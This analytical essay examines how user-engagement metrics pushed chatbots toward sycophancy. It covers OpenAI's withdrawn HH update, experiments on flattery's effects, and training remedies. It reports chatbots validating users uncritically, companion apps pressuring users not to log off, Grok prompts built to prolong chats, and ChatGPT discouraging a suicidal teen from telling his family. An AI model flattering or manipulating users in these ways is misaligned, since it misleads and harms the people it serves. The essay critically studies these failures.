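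The investigation describes a selection process close to the worked example above. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that people preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" in its own accounts but doesn't specify them, so the claim that HH made people more likely to return daily relies on these four employees.

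A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both may be true if the discussion never entered the formal results. But if the employees are right, some OpenAI staff had recognised the fault before the release, and OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than the user metrics.

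After the release, several teams examined what had gone into HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams concluded the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's public account states this conclusion less firmly.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an update from late March that had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the investigation, OpenAI returned to GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which may well have been true compared with HH. Reports of users harmed that spring and summer can't be attributed to HH alone, since it was live for only a few days.

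A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, may explain why the two versions were alike. People involved in the training told the Journal that GPT-4o had already learned from side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Internal dashboards showed how much the model added to the number of daily users, and one person who had worked on it described a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the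 model unsafe.

If this is accurate, the thumbs reward added to an existing dependence on users' preferences, and withdrawing one update could not undo the earlier training. The article doesn't name its sources or give any measurements. We would expect flattery to raise a model's popularity without raising its test scores, but we would expect the same from clearer and friendlier writing, which science tests don't measure.

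### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

OpenAI regards return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, not as engagement to pursue for its own sake. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". On OpenAI's podcast, Turley said that if someone comes back three months later, the company must have done something right.

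There are good reasons to measure whether users return rather than how long they stay. A chatbot that drafts a difficult email in one attempt produces a short session, but the user may return the following week. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning is a more deliberate choice than staying. Chai's thirty-day test showed that session length and retention can rank chatbots differently.

However, the argument needs a further condition when a company uses return to compare versions. Suppose each of two versions has 1,000 users.

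| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users it serves well | 600 | 500 |
| Share of these who return | 70% | 70% |
| Users it serves badly | 400 | 500 |
| Share of these who return | 40% | 60% |
| All users who return | 580 | 650 |

With both versions, people are more likely to return if the chatbot has served them well, so a return is some evidence of usefulness. Yet version B has the higher return rate while serving fewer people well, because it brings back a larger share of the people it has served badly, for instance by assuring them that they were right. Return rates are a reliable way to choose between versions only if the versions are about equally likely to bring back people they have served badly, and a change in personality is the kind of change that could make them differ.

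HH appears to be a real example of rewarding engagement over quality. If the four employees are right, it made users more likely to come back each day. OpenAI withdrew it within days because of how it responded to users.

Three months is plausibly a fairer test than a day, as OpenAI could argue, because users may tire of flattery. But five major updates in a year is about one every ten weeks, and a company on that schedule can't wait for three-month figures before choosing a candidate. It has to rely on early signs that users will return later, and the evidence that long-term return reflects value doesn't automatically apply to those signs.

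Attachment is a harder case because it may last. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some people wrote that they had lost their only friend. Turley told Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that this did not feel like something he had wanted to build, and called it a side effect. But someone who opens ChatGPT every day because it is their only friend is a complete success when measured by long-term return. To recognise the side effect, the company also needs information about why people come back.

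The same launch showed that usage figures can fail to reflect users' strong feelings. Turley said that growth looked healthy while power users were protesting, and that the data might not adequately capture how they felt. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers even though the figures gave it no reason to, and Turley warned that short-term decisions driven by metrics usually ruin a product. OpenAI evidently doesn't follow its usage figures mechanically, but in this case listening to users beyond the metrics meant bringing back the more agreeable model.

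Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o each day shortly before its planned retirement on 13 February 2026. The magazine estimated that this could still be about 100,000 people, which is too few to noticeably affect an average return rate.

### The metrics that companies have set since

In its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In its second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch if it had doubts about the model's behaviour, even when A/B test results looked good.

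OpenAI kept its growth targets. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He also wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

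In December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo. According to the Journal's article in Low, he called for "better use of user signals" and gave the top position on LM Arena as an example of what to aim for. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now have the benefits. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and a spokeswoman said it balanced feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

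OpenAI could meet a target for daily users through faster replies or better search, without choosing models by how often people return, and Turley has credited much of ChatGPT's growth to such improvements. But a team with such a target has a reason to prefer whichever candidate brings people back most often, which is how HH won. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so the pressure to grow has probably not eased.

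Turley's preferred measure has changed little. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an interview from March, the host asked him to divide 100 points among the metrics on his dashboard, and he said he would put all of them on long-term retention, because if enough people come back after three months, "you're really solving their problems". He had just said that no single metric could be optimised alone, and that the true measure of success was whether ChatGPT helped people achieve their goals. The two answers are consistent only if retention reflects how well ChatGPT helps people achieve their goals, which is the point in dispute.

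He also discussed retention curves that turn upwards because people who have left come back months later, which he attributed to the time it takes people to learn which tasks they can delegate. This explanation favours his case, since someone who returns after a long absence is probably not acting on habit. But better models and new features would produce the same curve, and the curve can't show whether the latest change in personality was good for anyone. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) still presented more frequent use, along with a broader range of tasks, as a sign that adoption was deepening. The range of tasks is perhaps more informative, because someone who keeps finding new uses for a chatbot has probably been satisfied with some of the old ones.

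Part of OpenAI's defence has weakened. In August 2025, Turley told Heath that the company had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT, because it offered a free product and people who liked it subscribed. He declined to rule out advertising, and by spring 2026 OpenAI was piloting advertisements. In May, the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* announced that the pilot would expand to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The trade publication PPC Land quotes OpenAI's principle that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and will put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. More conversations give a company more places to show advertisements, so this assurance now depends more on OpenAI keeping to its policy and less on its business model.

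OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 2026, is the company's latest public statement of how its models should behave. It organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The earlier Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. A written standard affects a release only if the company tests candidate models against it and lets a failure outweigh a good A/B result.

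Other developers have pursued use more openly, as Meta has with its character chatbots. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, apparently favoured measuring how much time users spent. Two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that Musk had championed "user active seconds" in many meetings (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026). Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

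The Post also obtained the instructions for Grok's companion characters. One told the chatbot to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled, and another told it to leave users "wanting more right now". Jaques and colleagues' chatbot had learned through training to ask questions because they increased its reward, whereas xAI's staff wrote the tactic into the prompt. Such a prompt would score better in an A/B test that measured active seconds if it kept people talking.

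## What agreeable and engaging chatbots do to their users

A company that releases whichever chatbot brings the most people back assumes that the qualities that bring them back are harmless. The best tests of this assumption are experiments that randomly assign people to more or less agreeable chatbots. Surveys and usage logs are weaker evidence because people choose how much to use a chatbot and what for. Reports of individual tragedies can't show how common a harm is, but they can reveal harms that researchers couldn't ethically try to produce in an experiment.

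### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., Science, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. Each request already had an answer from a professional columnist or a popular Reddit comment. GPT-4o judged whether each answer approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned to do.

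The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure that is a difference in percentage points. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human advisers approved in 39.1 per cent of the answers that took a clear side, and the models' average works out at 87.4 per cent. On these questions the gap is 48 points, so the models approved about 2.2 times as often as the humans, or 124 per cent more often.

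These rates leave out the roughly 70 per cent of answers that neither approved nor disapproved clearly. Across all the answers in the preprint's tables, humans approved in 12 per cent and disapproved in 19 per cent, while the models approved in 25 per cent and disapproved in 3 per cent. The gap in disapproval is thus even more striking than the gap in approval. However, popular Reddit comments may be blunter than a friend would be, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots are more agreeable than the people users would otherwise ask.

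Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. This selection sets the human rate of siding with the poster at zero, though any new panel of judges would disagree with some of the verdicts. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases when they had to give a one-word verdict, where random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. When they could answer freely, the rate was 56 per cent.

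A third test used statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When the models took a side, they approved 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 22 per cent for a small Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek's. This test had no human comparison.

### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such agreement on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unacceptable.

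The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after an approving reply than after a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
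| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The measure of willingness to make amends combined three statements, about apologising, acting to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew far more about their own lives than about an imagined dilemma. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologised, but they analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones.

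People also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. A company that tracked ratings and return visits would therefore tend to favour the version that made people less willing to apologise. A warmer tone did not change the effect on people's judgement. People trusted advice more when they thought it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

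The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chat, people's belief that they were right averaged about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. If a balanced reply would have left them at, say, 4.9, most of the difference would have come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and only 0.3 points from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which would make a neutral group hard to interpret.

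It is also unclear whether people in the live chat were wrong to feel more justified. Cheng and colleagues write in their preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous disputes, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, where either side might have a good case. The live experiment so far shows that agreement influences people, but not that it leads them to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the user with the silent friend had cancelled their last three meetings. A chatbot that says "You deserve better friends than that" would probably make the user less likely to apologize, but whether this is harmful depends on whether the user owes an apology.

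### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to affirm the user's views. For the neutral version, a second step removed validating language from each reply.

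In a preliminary study, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when other participants discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher on both kinds of support, though no more informative. After one conversation with it, they also expected to need more effort to feel understood by a friend, partner or relative, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. These two effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

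The main trial assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction is normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time.

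Ibrahim and colleagues found few other signs of harm. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, and felt about as well understood by them. The groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility, mood, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. Only one of the trial's four primary outcomes, the relative preference for advice from the AI, clearly differed between the two groups. The result on social satisfaction needs replication more than the one on advice, because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the researchers had registered it in advance.

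The researchers think satisfaction fell because people felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by those around them. People in the neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers assigned people to chatbots, not to levels of feeling understood, so this explanation rests partly on correlation.

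An additional experiment with 1,099 people is relevant to the problem with Cheng and colleagues' comparison. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise, but it suggests that flattery has a smaller effect when the alternative is a balanced reply instead of a reproach.

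Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled and for three turns each, and then choose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance, and the rest chose a chatbot that didn't flatter them. People who picked the sycophantic one said that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Companies collect similar side-by-side comparisons from users, which may therefore reward chatbots more for making users feel understood than for giving good advice.

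### Warning people about flattery

One response is to keep the chatbot agreeable but tell people what it does. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot from the earlier live chat. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner that stayed above the conversation, with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

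Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about agreement reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less willing to return. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were right or increase their willingness to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. The data support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, but only the first was statistically significant. The plausible range for the second runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so it includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers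 had decided in advance would matter. The evidence is firmer for willingness to make amends, where the strongest warning's effect was close to zero and the range excludes an improvement of 0.15.

A warning might therefore help a little, but it is not a substitute for a less sycophantic chatbot. The warning also left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, which may be why it helped so little.

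### Relief from loneliness

Feeling understood can also benefit people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposed that companions ease loneliness mainly by making users feel heard, and that this matters more than how competently the chatbot manages the conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experimental evidence for this idea. Talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, including in research that lasted a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

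Chatbots can relieve loneliness, which is a real benefit, and this relief comes from some of the same warmth that makes people rate them highly. For someone with nobody to talk to on a given evening, YouTube is a more relevant comparison than a close friend. But a human stranger may become a friend or introduce the person to others, so talking to a stranger may be more valuable later even if it brings no more relief at the time.

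The findings on loneliness and on social satisfaction are compatible. Someone may feel less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot and, after some weeks of it agreeing with them, find their friends a little less satisfying. The loneliness results don't show that flattery is necessary. In the three-week trial, even people with the neutral chatbot came to feel better understood by it, so a company may be able to provide much of the benefit without constant agreement.

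### A month of ChatGPT, and the problem with heavy use

None of the experiments so far varied how much people used a chatbot, which is what engagement metrics measure. The best-known evidence on heavy use comes from a joint project by OpenAI and MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

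At the end of the study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more emotional dependence and more compulsive use. This held when the researchers controlled for each person's score on the same measure early in the study. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, and their averages ranged from about one minute a day to almost 28.

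A link of this kind can appear even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users have a bad month, perhaps because a relationship ends. Half of them turn to the chatbot and become heavy users, while only a tenth of the other 800 do. Suppose also that 60 per cent of those who have a bad month and 20 per cent of the rest are lonely at the end of the month, however much they use the chatbot.

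| | Heavy users | Lonely at the end | Light users | Lonely at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad month | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Ordinary month | 80 | 16 | 720 | 144 |
| Total | 180 | 76 (42%) | 820 | 204 (25%) |

Heavy users are much lonelier, although using the chatbot made nobody lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because the relationship ended during the study. Loneliness may also lead to heavy use. The error could instead hide a harm, for instance if the people who were worst affected had dropped out. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,539 people had joined the trial, so more than 60 per cent did not complete it.

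*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the project's joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, states that the links with heavy use are correlations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but spent less time with others, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

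The random assignment of voices is more informative. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, versus 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab report that the engaging voice still led to no more negative outcomes than the neutral voice or text, which suggests that designs that increase use don't generally harm people. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

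This is limited evidence against the view that raising engagement always harms users. Comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out any harm the engaging voice might do by keeping them talking longer. The difference in use was also less than two minutes a day, so we can infer little from it about someone who talks to a companion for several hours.

To study ChatGPT use outside an experiment, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over three million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never had conversations with emotional content, but a small number showed signs such as seeking support in more than half of theirs. An A/B test could therefore show no change in average well-being while a small group became much worse off. Williams and colleagues' simulated experiments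 raised the same concern, because their chatbot learned to treat a susceptible 2 per cent of users differently from everyone else.

### Appeals to stay when users say goodbye

It is usually hard to tell from a long conversation whether the user wanted it to continue, unless they say goodbye. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a goodbye means the user's considered self has decided to stop, so any messages after it are more likely to reflect impulse or politeness.

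*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged a few messages with a chatbot, and then said it was leaving, with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies hinted at a benefit for staying or implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

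These replies go against a wish the user has just expressed, so they are a clearer case of engagement at the expense of quality than long sessions are. They may also affect lonely people more, since lonely people are among the most likely to use a companion chatbot and may feel guilty about leaving it. But the replies were collected with simulated users, who can't feel guilt or give up other plans to stay, so they show what the apps do but not how much it harms people.

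The replies also don't show how the apps came to behave this way. Training that rewards the next message would favour such tactics, since it counts a user leaving without answering as a failure. A developer could equally have written the tactics into the prompt, as xAI did when it instructed Grok's companions to keep conversations going, or the model may have picked them up from fiction and role-play. At Meta, by contrast, rewarding the chatbot for heart reactions from users made it say goodbye too often.

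### Users who notice the flattery

If people disliked flattery once they noticed it, they might leave, and a company that measured retention for long enough would learn to avoid flattering them. Complaints can also lead a company to avoid flattery, as when OpenAI quickly withdrew its April 2025 update.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) looked for reactions to sycophancy in about 144,000 posts and comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, pretending to be someone else, or asking Claude or Gemini the same question. Many found the praise tiresome or stopped trusting the answers, and some changed their instructions to get franker replies.

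People who were isolated, or who were dealing with trauma or poor mental health, often sought out the chatbot's affirmation and described it as support. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing it altogether. But users in the same forum said isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on the chatbot's praise, so those who report the greatest benefit may also be the most at risk.

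People who discuss ChatGPT on Reddit are probably more alert to its habits than most users, and the researchers searched for posts about flattery, so we can't tell from these results how many users notice it. In the warning-label experiment, people who were told about the flattery became only slightly less willing to return. Dissatisfied users probably put some pressure on companies, but the users who leave are those who recognise the problem, and companies can learn little from a retention figure about those who don't.

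### Crises and lawsuits

The most serious reported harms are delusions, psychiatric emergencies and deaths. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In the reported conversations, ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, and assured a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

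One of the people who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical instructions. After his parents sued that August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By the time the article appeared, the company faced five lawsuits over deaths.

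These crises are well established, but their causes are harder to determine. People who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot, just as people having a bad month do in the example above. Reporters also looked for cases that had gone wrong, so the number they found doesn't show how common such crises are. The same caution applies to favourable accounts. For example, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3 per cent of users of Replika, a companion app, said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives.

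OpenAI's own figures suggest that far more people are at risk than reporters can find. After releasing GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Some of them would have shown such signs without using ChatGPT, but a company with this many vulnerable users still has reason to worry about a chatbot that validates whatever it is told.

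We can also tell from a single conversation that a reply was dangerous, even when nobody can tell what would have happened without it. Giving a suicidal teenager practical instructions for killing himself is a serious failure, whatever his earlier state of mind. We don't need to know a chatbot's average effect on users to judge whether it behaved acceptably.

A wrongful-death suit alleges, but does not establish, that the company is legally responsible for a death. OpenAI has added safeguards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 ChatGPT was encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions, and the company was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Parents could get an alert if their child indicated plans to self-harm, and OpenAI was planning a more restrictive model for teenagers.

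Even if the plaintiffs prove that ChatGPT harmed people, they would not have shown that training on users' approval caused the harm. A dangerous reply might result from rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, from patterns in the text it first learned from, from its memory of earlier conversations, or from safeguards that fail as a conversation grows longer. The experiments don't identify the cause either, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be agreeable and then measured how its agreement affected people.

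## Training and testing methods that protect quality

If people tend to rate flattering advice highly when they first read it, one remedy is to ask them to rate it again after they have acted on it.

### Asking users later

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this remedy with a shopping assistant. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and asked about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A language model played the customer and rated the chatbot. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the requirement.

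The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned what they had bought. In the table, the value of a decision is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on price.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | Value of decision | Regret rate |
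|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that served them well. Liang and colleagues explain why training on such ratings goes wrong. If U is the value of an outcome s to the user, the two kinds of feedback estimate

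immediate: the average of U(s), with s drawn from what the user believes after the conversation

delayed: the average of U(s), with s drawn from a model of the world

Making the user too optimistic can raise the first average but not the second, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. Even an inaccurate simulation therefore doesn't reward exaggeration, though a chatbot might still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. The later ratings also miss cases where the chatbot talked people out of buying a good product. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not regret missing it.

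Developers can use a simulation to check whether a television has an 8K screen, but not to reliably predict whether a silent friend would welcome a message. For that kind of advice, they need to ask real users. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a conversation after it ends and again when a related email, such as a booking confirmation, arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

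Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The ratings are weak evidence of a general decline, because trust was the only one of five qualities to change significantly (p = 0.045), and one such result in five tests could easily be chance. Homework made up 69 per cent of the captured conversations, and relationship advice was rare. Repeated questions made one participant warier of the chatbot's praise, so a follow-up survey may change the opinions it measures.

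### Setting a floor instead of adding scores

Developers who collect better feedback still have to combine it with other signals. Han and colleagues at Meta added up weighted scores, which lets a reply make up for poor advice with charm. A developer can instead set a floor on helpfulness and let the other score decide only among the replies that clear it. Suppose three replies to the user with the silent friend have these scores:

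| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You deserve better friends than that" | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| A question about what happened, and a suggestion to send one short message | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A numbered list of possible reasons for the silence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The first reply has the highest sum, but a minimum helpfulness of 0.6 rules it out. The second reply then wins because people like it more than the list. A weight on approval between 0.50 and 0.71 would also have selected the second reply, but that range differs from one conversation to the next.

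*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a similar idea to limit harm. A cost model, trained on people's judgements of harmfulness, gives each reply a score c, and training solves

maximise E(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base), subject to E(c) ≤ τ

where r is the helpfulness reward and τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The usual method subtracts λ · (E(c) − τ) from the objective, raises λ while the average cost is above the limit, and lowers it when the cost is below. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and training finds the weight. The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate ones did less well than the adjustable weight.

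To keep the pursuit of engagement from lowering quality, a developer could use predicted engagement as r and any shortfall in helpfulness as c. The experiment traded helpfulness against harm, so it doesn't show how well that would work.

A chatbot can also meet a limit on an average while failing some users badly. If its helpfulness is 0.8 in nine conversations out of ten and −1 in the tenth, it averages 0.62 and clears a floor of 0.6. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that harmed only the most susceptible 2 per cent of users could have met such a limit easily. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the usual method guarantees even the average limit only for an average of the policies produced during training, which is not a model anyone can deploy. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies whenever the expected cost exceeds the limit, but that cost is still an average over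 all conversations. Newer methods described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) address the problem more directly, by replacing the average with a limit that holds with high probability or by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

A developer can also cap a reward that a chatbot could exploit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that trains a chatbot to reach a target reward while staying as close as possible to the base model. The target is the point where more reward stops improving true quality. This point is hard to find because the developer needs a trustworthy measure to see where quality peaks.

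### Rewarding the whole conversation

Rewards for single replies favour an immediate answer even when a question would lead to a better one. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by where the conversation goes next. A language model plays the user, continues the conversation for a few turns in several different ways, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

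score = (success at the task) − min(λ · length, 1) + (interactivity)

Length is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ sets the size of the length penalty, and a language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The formula rewards the chatbot for engaging the user but penalizes it for taking up their time, whereas Chai's continuation label rewarded a chatbot just for getting another message.

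In a study with 201 crowdworkers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model and the work took 10.4 per cent less time. This is encouraging because a measure of session length would have counted the improvement as a loss. But the formula's first term scores success against a reference, such as an original article or the answer to a mathematics problem. Advice about a friendship has no such reference, and without that term the formula rewards only brief, lively conversation.

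The method also depends on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and tested them on 283 people. When an ordinary chatbot played the user, the trained assistant beat the original in 51 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from messages that real users wrote to ChatGPT, the trained assistant won 58 per cent. Role-playing chatbots are too cooperative and too clear, so the assistant had learned to serve users unlike most real ones. Using a larger simulator helped when it was trained on real messages, but not much when it was a role-playing chatbot.

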